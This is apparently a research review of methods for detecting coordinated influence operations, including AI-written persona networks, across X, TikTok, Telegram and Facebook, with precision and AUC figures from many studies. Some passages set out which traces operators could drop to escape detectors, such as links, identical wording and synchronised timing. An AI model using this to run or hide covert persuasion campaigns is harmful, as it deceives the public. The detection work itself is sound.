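The cases don't support a general move away from outside links. Eight of the 13 operations in the table linked to outside pages or ran a website of their own, although the Kenyan operator is known to have posted links only when advertising retail brands. Four of the eight had built a site they wanted people to visit or trust, and Data Center Bandwagon used real newspapers to look credible. The evidence is better for the broad form of the second claim, which covers replies, likes, hashtags and new posts as well as reshares. Nearly all the networks worked inside platforms in at least one of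 these ways, and several apparently did nothing else. The narrower prediction, that AI-written networks would mainly reshare and avoid links, doesn't fit most of the known cases.

The networks that matter for the fourth claim, those that work on several platforms without sharing links, are rare among the known cases. Most of the networks with no known website appeared only on X, so there is no second platform to compare. Of the 2026 cases, this applies to Green Cicada's return, Tech and Tariffs and, as far as anyone has reported, the Kenyan political tweets. The Burke Institute spread across five platforms, but its posts kept promoting the same site. The networks found only on X may have been active elsewhere without anyone looking, since X investigates its own platform and Clemson's archive of suspended accounts covers X.

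The 2025 influence service comes closest. It had accounts on X and Facebook and no known website to promote. Another candidate is an operator in Bangladesh who, according to Anthropic, had Claude invent news stories in Bengali and turned them into videos for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. A third is the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, which OpenAI traced across X, YouTube, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. OpenAI's models had not produced the campaign's posts, but its Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. Posts on different platforms used the same cartoons and the same rare hashtag, which translates as "right-wing symbiont".

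## Detecting coordinated accounts inside one platform

Most methods for finding coordinated accounts on a single platform look for accounts that do the same unusual things, because people acting independently rarely do. Two strangers may both reshare a famous footballer's announcement, but they are unlikely to reshare the same eight posts by a nurse with thirty followers. Few of these methods require the posts to contain links.

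### From actions to clusters

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, describe the usual procedure. An investigator picks one kind of action, such as resharing, and lists the posts that each account reshared. Software then compares every pair of lists and gives the pair a score called cosine similarity. If one account reshared *m* posts, the other reshared *n*, and *c* of the posts are the same, the simplest version is

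similarity = *c* / √(*m* × *n*)

Suppose two accounts each reshare 10 posts and 8 are the same. Their similarity is 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8. If they have only one post in common, it is 0.1.

This version treats a post that half the platform reshared like one that hardly anybody noticed. Investigators therefore usually weight rare actions more heavily, with a formula called TF-IDF that comes from text search. In a common form, the weight of a post is the number of times the account reshared it, multiplied by the logarithm of *N*/*k*, where *N* is the number of accounts in the data and *k* is the number that reshared the post. The similarity of two accounts with weights *a* and *b* is then

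similarity = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

In data on 1,000 accounts, a post that 500 of them reshared has a weight of about 0.7, and a post that five reshared has a weight of about 5.3. If 500 accounts reshared each of the eight posts that appear on both lists in the example, and five reshared each of the other posts, the similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.06. If five accounts reshared each of the eight and 500 reshared each of the others, it rises above 0.99.

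The investigator uses the scores to link the accounts into a network, with stronger ties between more similar accounts, then drops the weak ties and looks at the dense clusters that remain. Earlier studies often kept only the strongest 0.5% of ties. Luceri and colleagues instead keep the accounts with the highest eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts tied to many well-connected accounts. An account that moderately resembles fifty others can then rank higher than one that closely resembles only one.

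### Six kinds of trace

The same procedure works for most kinds of action. Researchers call each kind a trace.

| Trace | What counts as a match | Needs external links? |
|---|---|---|
| Reshares | Resharing the same posts | No |
| Links | Posting the same web addresses or domains | Usually |
| Hashtags | Using the same hashtags, often in the same order | No |
| Text | Writing posts with similar wording or meaning | No |
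| Timing | Posting or resharing at nearly the same moment | No |
| Replies | Replying to the same accounts, or writing similar replies | No |

Only co-link detection depends on web addresses, and even those can point to pages on the same platform. Text-similarity detection compares the posts themselves instead of the lists. A language model converts each post into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detector computes the cosine similarity between two posts' strings. Luceri and colleagues delete web addresses before this step, so the same post looks identical with or without a link. They also leave out posts of fewer than four words, which produce too many accidental matches.

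The table leaves out likes because none of the studies described here used them to connect accounts. The tram firm's accounts could therefore like one another's complaints without adding to any of the traces in the table.

### How well the traces find known operations

To compare traces, researchers need operations whose members they already know. Twitter used to publish the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in state-backed operations. Luceri and colleagues studied accounts from Chinese, Cuban, Iranian, Russian and Venezuelan operations, and from a combined group for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. They compared these accounts with organic accounts that used the same hashtags in the same periods. The whole dataset contained 49 million tweets.

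The next table reports each detector's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen account from the operation a higher score than a randomly chosen organic account. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. "Fast reshares" means resharing posts from the same accounts within seconds of when they appear.

| Operation | Reshares | Fast reshares | Links | Hashtags | Text | All five |
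|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Cuba | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Egypt and UAE | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Iran | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Russia | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Averaged over the six rows, reshares and links do about equally well, at roughly 0.82 each. Links are the best single trace for Russia, China and, narrowly, Venezuela, while another trace beats them for Cuba, Iran, and the Egyptian and Emirati accounts. Without links, the best single-trace score would fall from 0.89 to 0.78 for Russia and from 0.84 to 0.76 for China. This comparison assumes that operators who gave up links would have changed nothing else, but they would presumably have posted something in their place.

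Each trace also misses accounts that never perform the action it records. The link network contained 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while the reshare network contained 94% of the Cuban accounts and 58% of the Chinese ones. The network that combined all five traces contained 84% to 97% of each operation's accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) also argues for combining several kinds of coordination and tracking how they change over time.

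AUC is a poor measure of how many innocent accounts an investigator would have to rule out. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, and recall is the share of the operation's accounts that the detector flags. With one standard way of dropping weak ties, co-reshare detection had an average precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.47, while co-link detection had an average precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.29. Choosing accounts by centrality instead of by the strength of individual ties raised precision by 0.42 on average, with similar recall.

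Luceri and colleagues got better results by training a classifier on accounts already known to be part of an operation. When they mixed the operations together, the classifier reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70. In a related test, they removed one trace at a time from the combined network, and removing reshares reduced performance the most.

### Why leaving out links does not hide a resharing network

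In the tram example, suppose each of the forty accounts reshares the same ten of the nurse's posts and ten unrelated posts about football or the weather, and that no two accounts choose the same unrelated posts. Any two accounts then have half their reshares in common, so their unweighted similarity is 0.5. If the data cover 100,000 accounts, and about 1,000 of them reshared each unrelated post, weighting raises the similarity to 0.74, because hardly anyone outside the firm reshared the nurse's posts.

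Co-reshare detection doesn't depend on what the nurse's posts contain. It looks for accounts that reshare the same posts, which is how these accounts spread her complaint, so removing links still leaves the strongest sign of coordination. It also makes little difference whether a person or an AI wrote the complaint. The fox8 network used ChatGPT for its posts and replies. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) tested co-reshare detection on that network and reported a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00 in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*.

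### Replies are harder

A network that only replies has no reshares to compare. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) studied groups of accounts that flood someone's posts with replies. They examined 43 operations that Twitter disclosed between 2018 and 2021, and treated a tweet as targeted if it received at least five direct replies from the operations' accounts. Most targets were prominent people and organisations, such as journalists, news outlets and politicians.

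The first of two classifiers identifies tweets that an operation targeted with replies. Its precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.87 when half the tweets in the test were targeted. The second identifies the operation's accounts among everyone who replied to a targeted tweet. Its precision was 0.93 and its recall 0.92 when the test had equal numbers of operation accounts and ordinary repliers.

In the full data, ordinary repliers outnumbered the operations' accounts by more than a hundred to one. At that ratio, precision fell to 0.70 and recall to 0.72, which means about 5,500 of the operations' 7,670 accounts were correctly flagged, along with about 2,400 ordinary repliers. That is still useful, since the false flags are less than 0.3% of the 874,248 ordinary repliers.

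Pote and colleagues found that the most important clue was how closely an account's replies resembled other people's replies to the same tweet. The operations' accounts were also young, with a median age of about four and a half months, compared with about two years for ordinary repliers. A classifier trained on one operation often worked on others, but the one trained on the Serbian operation had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.53 on the Saudi operation.

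All these replies predate ChatGPT. The thirty accounts that answer the nurse would still be fairly easy to detect, because they all reply to one post and an investigator can compare them directly. The AI-written accounts in the yard-sign network instead answered real users across many conversations. When two accounts never reply to the same post, an investigator loses the strongest clue in this study, which comes from comparing replies under the same post. Account age may still be a clue, but many honest accounts are new too.

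### What worked on TikTok

TikTok gives researchers fewer ways to link accounts than X does, because people repost relatively little and the platform has no clear equivalent of X's retweet networks and reply chains. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to 793,000 videos about the American election that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024. They had no list of known operations, so they inspected the clusters by hand and could not calculate precision or recall.

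Matching hashtags exposed a cluster of 68 accounts in August, all of which used the same hashtags in the same order. Their usernames all started with a presidential candidate's name, their videos had the same watermark, and the accounts posted within five minutes of one another. More than a third of the videos had synthetic voices, of nine types, but varying the voices didn't prevent detection through hashtags.

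Co-link detection found another group of accounts (16 in August and 33 in September) that all sent viewers to a page promoting a film about a candidate. When the researchers compared posting times instead, they found the same group, plus members that co-link detection had missed because they had not posted the link. The earlier Twitter study, however, had tried synchronised posting times and dropped them as ineffective.

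Several other traces did not reveal coordinated accounts. Comparing the words spoken in videos connected far too many people, because users constantly reuse the same clips of speeches and news. Comparing comments grouped people who had watched the same news videos. Comparing replies produced a cluster of very active partisans, but they did not post in sync or write alike, and the researchers concluded that they were sincere. Links in comments mostly led to other TikTok videos. The researchers could not test reposts, because there were few in the data and TikTok's research interface gave little access to them.

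### Campaigns a language model wrote

On X, the tram firm would reach more people if its forty accounts each wrote a complaint than if they all reshared the same one. A detector would then have no matching reshares to find, and a language model can word each complaint differently so that no sentences match either. The TeleTwin study by Antonakaki and Ioannidis is the closest test of whether a detector would still find such a campaign.

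The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran from March to August 2025. They inserted fictional campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels into a copy of this data, so they knew exactly which channels were fake. They posted nothing on Telegram. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote all the fake channels' posts. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and had ten ordinary posts a day, plus one or four that pushed an invented story.

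The campaigns covered 20 combinations of wording, timing, size and link use, with three campaigns generated for each. Five detectors then ranked all the channels.

| Detector | Where it worked | Where it struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: perfect | Reworded posts: 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Shared links | Campaigns with a common link: perfect | Campaigns without one: no information |
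| Timing | Posts within five minutes: 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Shared words | Most reworded campaigns with distinctive names: 0.86 to 0.93 | Five-channel campaigns: 0.63 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day: 0.87 to 0.94 |

The figures are AUCs. Comparing the meaning of posts found every campaign with four posts a day, even when half its channels wrote in Russian and half in English. So a campaign with no links and no repeated sentences was still easy to find if it kept making the same point.

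The AUCs in the table make detection of the quieter campaigns look better than it was. With an AUC of 0.94, on average only one of the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. When each channel also restated the story in its own voice, the AUC was 0.87, and the top ten usually contained no campaign channels. The real channels that most resembled one another ranked higher than the campaign's.

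To catch 80% of the channels in that hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the organic channels. With up to 195 organic channels and ten fake ones, that is roughly 30 false flags for every eight correct ones. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are rough.

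TeleTwin did not test co-reshare detection. The campaigns consisted of original posts, and the identical-text detector ignored Telegram forwards. The results therefore apply to networks that write original posts, and do not show how well a network that forwards its own messages could avoid detection.

### Changes in behaviour

Another approach is to examine how an account's behaviour changes over time. Ariyarathne and colleagues turn each account's history into a string of letters, such as T for a new post, r for a reshare and p for a reply, with other symbols for pauses and content such as links and hashtags. They split the string into sessions wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour, then measure how much each session differs from the one before. They summarise the pattern of those differences in 20 numbers per account, which a classifier compares with the same measurements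 for known accounts.

People tend to vary their behaviour moderately, while automated accounts often vary theirs very little or a great deal. Accounts in the same operation also tend to vary in the same way. The method doesn't use the text of posts, so rewording them has no direct effect on it.

The researchers tested it on fox8 and on 32 state-backed operations, always with equal numbers of coordinated and organic accounts.

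| Detector | fox8: precision | fox8: recall | 32 operations: precision | 32 operations: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reshares | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Hashtags | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Timing | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

Co-reshare detection looks poor on the 32 operations, which seems to contradict the earlier Twitter study. The results for individual operations help explain this. Its F1 was 0.95 or higher on four operations and zero on nine. About half of its scores were close to 0.67, the score a detector gets by flagging every account when half are coordinated. It seems to have worked very well where accounts reshared the same posts and to have been almost useless elsewhere. The tests also covered limited periods of activity, which would leave fewer reshares to compare. Mannocci and colleagues, who reviewed 125 papers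 on coordination, warn that the variety of methods makes results hard to compare across studies.

The behaviour-change detector also had an advantage because, for each operation, the researchers hid one account at a time and trained the classifier on all the others. An investigator who has already found most of a network could use it this way to find the rest. Someone looking for an unknown network has no such examples, but co-reshare detection doesn't need any to start.

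### Recognising AI-written text

An investigator might look for machine-written posts instead of coordination, but short posts make this difficult. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut essays of about 300 words to 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 words, and every detector it tested got worse as the text got shorter. Many posts on X are shorter than 50 words.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built a test around realistic AI imitations of real users' messages. They collected 73,521 messages by Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. For each message, they gave a language model a description of the user, and sometimes examples of how that person had written in similar discussions, and had it write its own reply at the same point in the conversation. The imitations averaged 136 characters,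 and the real messages averaged 156.

Five comparison detectors had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70 on these messages, while classifiers built on large language models and trained on the new data reached 0.96 to 0.97. On fox8 tweets, which came from a different platform and a different model, the same classifiers reached only 0.71 to 0.72, and the comparison detectors reached 0.54 to 0.62. A detector that does well on the kind of text it was trained on can therefore lose most of its advantage on a network that wasn't in its training data.

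Trokhymovych and colleagues, however, average the scores of all an account's messages. If scores were normally distributed and errors were independent, averaging ten posts would raise an AUC of 0.72 to about 0.97. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because if the classifier misclassifies one post as artificial due to a careful writer's style, it will probably misclassify the next nine.

The imitations also contained fewer links, with a link rate of 0.6% compared with 4.2% for the real messages. The rate rose to 0.9% when the model was given examples of the user's earlier writing. This gives the second claim a little support, because it suggests that models asked to sound like ordinary users seldom add links unprompted. But the researchers did not give the models a campaign or a site to promote, or tell them whether to include links.

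Further training makes a model's posts harder to recognise as AI-written. According to *When Detection Fails* (2025), training GPT-4o further on social media text reduced detectors' accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. Human readers also found tweets from a further-trained model harder to spot than those from the ordinary one. They had expected AI to write formally and to overuse emojis and hashtags.

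AI-text detectors also mistakenly flag human writing. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test in which a detector flagged up to 8% of genuine research abstracts as AI-written, and reports that such errors disproportionately affect non-native English speakers. Even when a detector is right, its result is weak evidence that an account is deceptive, because honest users, such as a shopkeeper posting the daily special, may also have a model write their posts.

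### Do AI personas look independent?

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that AI agents make manipulation "fundamentally difficult to detect". It bases this on four properties of the agents, including that they are indistinguishable from people and can persist for a long time. If so, forty AI-run accounts with different life stories would look like separate people.

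Simulations suggest that this independence is hard to achieve. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, the campaign agents' posts were far more alike than the ordinary agents' posts, although the campaign agents were free to choose their own wording. In another part of the TeleTwin study, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a language model run 100 simulated Telegram channels, each with the description and writing samples of a real channel. A simple classifier based on short sequences of letters distinguished the simulated posts from the real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

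The simulated channels also forwarded the same messages more often than real channels did, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Among messages that at least one channel forwarded, 3.2% reached four or more channels, compared with 1.1% in the real data. Agents that pick their own reshares may therefore produce more co-reshares for detectors to find than human operators would, simply because the same model tends to select the same posts.

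When Antonakaki and Ioannidis added campaign channels to the simulated network, comparing meaning hardly worked any more, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61. The ordinary simulated channels had already converged, resembling one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the first test, which diluted their message, but the researchers consider this the smaller cause.

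Similarity between AI-written accounts helps detection only while most of the other accounts belong to people who write for themselves. If many residents start asking a model to polish their posts about the tram, the firm's accounts will be harder to pick out even if those accounts don't change. Both simulations relied on a single model that was already dated by late 2026, and neither included an attempt to make the agents more varied. They show that AI personas don't automatically look independent, but leave open whether the personas could be made to.

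### Fans, activists and persuaded residents

Methods for detecting coordinated accounts would flag both a singer's fans and campaigners who reshare every post from their organisation. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that this kind of ordinary community activity made a classifier less accurate, as did operations missing from its training data.

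Some detectors flag a fixed share of accounts as suspicious, so they will flag some even in a debate with no fake accounts. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, used data on the 2019 British election in which earlier researchers had marked accounts as coordinated if their similarity was in the top 1%. Di Marco and colleagues treat these accounts as coordinated but do not call them inauthentic, because the data do not show who was behind them.

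A campaign that persuades real users can also cause false positives. In the TeleTwin simulation, some ordinary channels picked up a campaign's story and repeated it in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them along with the campaign. In the tram city, residents who believed the nurse and wrote their own complaints about the road to the hospital could look like members of the network that had persuaded them.

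The share of flagged accounts that are false positives depends heavily on how rare coordinated accounts are. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) notes that they usually make up a tiny share of real data, while most earlier studies assume a much larger one. The behaviour-change detector had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.88 when half the accounts were coordinated, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the organic accounts. If only one account in a hundred were coordinated and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 7.6%, meaning it would flag roughly twelve organic accounts for every coordinated one.

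Stricter cut-offs reduce this problem but miss more of the network. In the Twitter study, Luceri and colleagues found a centrality threshold that kept precision above 99%, though the average AUC could then be as low as about 0.70. Investigators can also require several traces to match, as in the TikTok clusters, where accounts shared hashtags and watermarks, had near-identical usernames and posted minutes apart. The singer's fans would use the same hashtag in the same hour, but their accounts would have different histories and friends, and plenty of posts about other things.

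## What detection across platforms can and cannot see

An investigator who has found the tram firm's accounts on X and suspects a second set on Telegram needs something that appears on both platforms. Reshares don't help, because forty accounts reposting the nurse's complaint on X all point to a post on X, while a forward on Telegram points to a Telegram message. The two lists of reshared posts therefore have no entries in common. A web address is the same on every platform. If accounts on X and channels on Telegram keep posting the same unusual addresses, the investigator can compare them all in one dataset as though they were on a single platform.

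In their review of 125 papers, Mannocci and colleagues list only ten that analysed several platforms, and most of the others used Twitter data. They point out that platforms can have different roles in a campaign. Organisers of a hate attack might plan it in private groups on a messaging app, then flood someone's comments on another platform. An investigator might notice people joining the same groups on the first platform and a burst of comments on the second, but have no shared address to connect the two.

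### Three platforms before the 2024 election

The most detailed example of the link-based approach is *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024). It uses public posts about the American election from May and June 2024, collected with a list of search terms.

| Platform | Accounts, pages or channels | Posts | Different web addresses | Posts per account |
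|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 6,137 | 46,310 | 15,009 | 7.5 |
| X | 178,379 | 6,021,428 | 582,052 | 34 |
| Telegram | 15,537 | 4,309,880 | 2,087,078 | 277 |

They looked for coordination in two ways, one of which was to compare the links that accounts posted. For this comparison, they kept only accounts that had posted at least ten different links. They expanded shortened links, dropped the most common ones and any that appeared fewer than five times, and calculated the weighted similarity of each pair of accounts, first within each platform and then across platforms. To decide which accounts to flag, they raised the cut-offs for similarity and centrality until even the loosest remaining group was tightly connected. On Telegram, the density of that group jumped from 0.18 to 0.87, where 1 means that every account is tied to every other.

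The researchers compared text only within each platform, because they considered comparisons between platforms unreliable when X posts, Facebook posts and Telegram chat messages differ so much in length and style. They prepared the posts much as Luceri and colleagues had, left out reshares, and compared only posts published within a day of each other. They counted two accounts as connected if their average similarity was at least 0.95, then flagged the top 0.5% of accounts by centrality.

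This design could connect a Telegram channel to an account on X only if both had posted the same web address. If the tram firm had run the same quarrel on both platforms without links, the text comparison might have found two separate groups, but the method could not have connected them.

Comparing platforms revealed a lot when accounts did post links. One large group connected Telegram channels with accounts on X, while the flagged Facebook accounts remained mostly separate. The group linked most often to The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, with 23,513 shares. About 1% of the Telegram channels posted nearly half of the links to Russian state-affiliated media, and none of these channels belonged to a media organisation.

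### Two methods, almost no overlap

Cinus and colleagues found almost entirely different accounts through links than through text. The table gives the number of accounts flagged on each platform. The link figures are calculated from the totals and the overlap.

| | Telegram | X | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by text | 57 | 221 | 16 |
| Flagged by links | about 179 | about 547 | 9 |
| Total flagged | 233 | 764 | 25 |
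| Flagged by both, as a share of the total | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0% |

On Telegram, an overlap of 1.3% means three channels, so an investigator who compared only links would have missed 54 of the 57 channels that published nearly identical text. Within X alone, links had exposed only 19 accounts, so matching X with another platform must have exposed more than 500 of the others.

Cinus and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that different networks use different methods, in line with earlier research. They may be right, but strict cut-offs would also produce a small overlap. When they tested their approach on 26 known operations, its precision was above 0.9 but its recall was about 0.1. Suppose two methods with that recall are independently applied to a network of 1,000 accounts. Each would flag about 100, and on average ten of the 190 flagged accounts would be flagged by both, an overlap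 of about 5%, even though one operator ran them all. The real overlaps were lower still, which suggests that the groups did differ, though probably less than one would conclude from the percentages alone.

### QAnon slogans and AI-written text

About 1.66% of the content in the 57 Telegram channels flagged by text contained a QAnon keyword, compared with 0.12% in other channels. The flagged channels used the slogan "wwg1wga" 1,260 times, while all the other channels together used it 520 times. Kim and Kim had searched for this slogan on Facebook. Cinus and colleagues also searched for it when collecting their data, so it is probably more common in their data than on Telegram as a whole. That doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, because both came from the same collection. The coordinated accounts on X used their most frequent QAnon keyword only five times.

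Few of these channels were also in the link results, so QAnon material is a good example of what a search for shared addresses can miss. It is less clear that the channels were an influence operation, because believers who copy the same messages into several channels would produce the same pattern.

Coordinated accounts published more AI-written text than organic accounts on Telegram, less on Facebook, and about as much on X. Facebook had the most AI-written content among both coordinated and organic accounts.

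In tests on texts by people and by two language models, the classifier behind these results had a precision between 0.87 and 0.97, but it found only 50% to 67% of the AI-written texts. Because half the texts in each test were AI-written, these scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the human texts from Facebook, 7% of those from X and 2.5% of those from Telegram. The higher error rate on Facebook may explain some of its apparent lead in AI-written content. Comparing coordinated and organic accounts on the same platform is more reliable, but the coordinated group on Facebook had only 25 members, most of whom worked for one company.

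### Sixteen accounts from one broadcaster

All 16 Facebook accounts that the text comparison flagged belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American news network. Cinus and colleagues checked the accounts' posts by hand and found nothing misleading, conspiratorial or inflammatory, apart from a news item quoting a Republican politician who accused Joe Biden of using "supplements".

The detector's similarity score correctly indicated coordination, because a media company that publishes the same text on several of its pages is coordinating. But nothing suggests that the pages hid their connection, so they do not meet the definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. All 16 results were apparently false positives for deception.

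The 16 accounts still count towards the Facebook totals, where they make up nearly two-thirds of the coordinated group. That group's posts had a median of 317 likes, comments and shares, compared with 89 for organic accounts. The 16 accounts may help explain this difference, since an established news network already has an audience. They may also explain why the group published relatively little AI-written text. Both results are therefore weak evidence about covert campaigns on Facebook.

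### Links as a trail

Shared links can also lead an investigator to parts of a campaign outside the collected data. *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations* (Minici, Cinus and colleagues, 2024) uses 17.8 million election posts by 2.7 million users, all collected from X between May and July 2024. The researchers compared the links that accounts posted in May and kept the top 1% of accounts by centrality, which left 34.

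The researchers then read the accounts' profiles and followed their links. Fifteen profiles contained the same question about whether readers were tired of fake news, with the same spelling mistake. The links led to supposed news sites, four of which were copies of one another. The sites promoted a YouTube channel that some of the accounts also advertised. Four accounts had posted AI-generated images, including one that mocked Biden and others that showed Donald Trump as powerful and victorious. By late October, X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts and restricted two.

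Minici and colleagues describe this as an operation across X, YouTube and the wider web, although they had no dataset from YouTube. The investigators used the links first to group the accounts and then to find where else to look. Without the links, the identical profile text and a photo that three accounts posted separately might have connected some of the accounts on X, but neither would have led to the YouTube channel.

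An operator who leaves out links therefore removes two kinds of evidence. The tram firm would lose little by doing this, but the operators of these 34 accounts apparently wanted visitors, so leaving out links would have defeated part of their purpose.

### Addresses that stay inside a platform

The third claim, that cross-platform detection depends on shared links, needs qualifying even for the link method. Cinus and colleagues included links to the platforms themselves as well as to outside websites, so the shared item could be a post on X or a Telegram message. The third most common destination in their cross-platform network was Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, with 7,800 shares.

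In the tram case, the firm's Telegram channels might post a link to the nurse's complaint on X. If the firm's X accounts also pasted that link into their posts, the link method could match the two groups even though neither had linked to a website outside social media. Only the Telegram posts would count as containing an external link.

This would work only if the accounts posted enough addresses. A network that quotes the nurse once would not meet the requirement of ten different addresses, and a repost made with X's button does not have to include an address in the text. An operator can also copy the complaint into a new Telegram message, leaving no address for a search to match.

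### Comparing wording and timing

Barbero, op den Camp and colleagues (2023) compared the posts themselves across platforms in *Multi-Modal Embeddings for Isolating Cross-Platform Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media*. The posts were about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation that Russian state media and supporters of Bashar al-Assad had tried to discredit. The data contained 15,314 posts from Twitter, 1,146 from Facebook and 481 from Reddit.

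The method first grouped posts with similar wording, then split each group by time so that every post was within 52 seconds of another in its group. Some versions also added a network that connected users to the videos they had linked to. The method left out retweets and covered only messages that brought new material onto a platform.

Nobody knew which posts belonged to a campaign, so the researchers checked the groups indirectly. They used ratings of how factual each video's YouTube channel was and assumed that a campaign would promote channels with similar ratings. In 96% of the groups found from wording and timing alone, the channels all had the same rating. Adding the network of links did not change that figure.

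This suggests that the method doesn't need links to form its groups, but the test was easy. Nearly three-quarters of the rated posts had the lowest possible rating, so about 59% of random pairs would have had the same rating. Most groups consisted of posts with identical text, which probably often accompanied the same video. The researchers had collected all the posts by searching for links to YouTube videos, so the data contained no campaigns without links.

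Most of the grouped posts also came from one platform. In the version that Barbero and colleagues examined most closely, 1,920 of the 2,098 posts were tweets. The researchers do not say how many groups included posts from more than one platform. Their method would probably miss the tram firm's accounts, which would word each complaint differently and post hours apart.

A more recent attempt is aimed at AI-written campaigns. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, analysed 353,223 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities. They gave each channel or community a score,

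score = ¼ (*H* + *B* + *R* − *D*)

Here *H* is how similar a source's posts are in meaning, *B* is how much it posts in bursts, *R* is how many three-word phrases it shares with other channels, and *D* is the variety of its vocabulary. Each measure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each news event. A high score means a source is repetitive, posts in bursts and uses the same phrases as others.

The scores don't identify coordinated sources reliably. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel, ranked first for four of the six events, but a channel that translates material from the front line in Ukraine ranked first for the diplomacy between Donald Trump and Ukraine. A Reddit community about military affairs scored fairly high partly because its members use the same technical terms. Rybar, the pro-Russian network whose writers OpenAI had caught using ChatGPT, had the lowest score of the Telegram channels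 for every event. Its channel publishes in Russian, which has more word forms than English and shares no three-word phrases with English posts.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis had no labelled examples, so they report neither precision nor recall. They also caution that Telegram and Reddit need separate thresholds. Their method ranks sources from both platforms in one list but doesn't match accounts on one with accounts on the other. They compared phrases only between Telegram channels, and four of the six events had no Reddit data. The study is therefore a weak counterexample to the third claim.

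### Comparing narratives

A more promising approach compares what accounts talk about and ignores how they phrase it. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (Gerard, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) removes web addresses, hashtags and mentions from posts, then groups posts with similar meanings into narratives. It describes each account by how often that account contributes to each narrative, giving more weight to uncommon ones. Two accounts count as close if they repeatedly contribute to the same uncommon narratives, even if they are on different platforms and never repeat each other's words.

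They tested this on accounts from a Chinese and an Iranian operation that Twitter had identified. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the method compared | China | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Reshares | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Links | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Similar text | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Five traces combined | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Narratives | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Narratives worked much better than links, but the comparison has limits. Links had an AUC of 0.84 on Chinese accounts in the earlier Twitter study by Luceri and colleagues, so their value varies with the dataset. The comparison also used a classifier trained on accounts already labelled as part of each operation. All these accounts were on Twitter, so the test shows that the method can detect operations without links, but it doesn't show that the method can match them across platforms.

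The same team ran a cross-platform test, using posts from X and Truth Social to predict which topics each user would discuss next. The narrative method had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.43 for links. Predicting that someone will soon post about election fraud does not show that the person works with others.

Some of the same researchers extended the idea to four platforms. In *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction*, Gerard, Blas and colleagues (2025) used 5.7 million posts from X, TikTok, Truth Social and Telegram to try to predict whether a story on one platform would soon appear on another. A language model first reduced each post or video transcript to the claims it made. This largely solved the problem that had led Cinus and colleagues to compare text only within platforms. A classifier could identify which platform a text came from 67% of the time before this step and 26% of the time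 after it, about the same as guessing.

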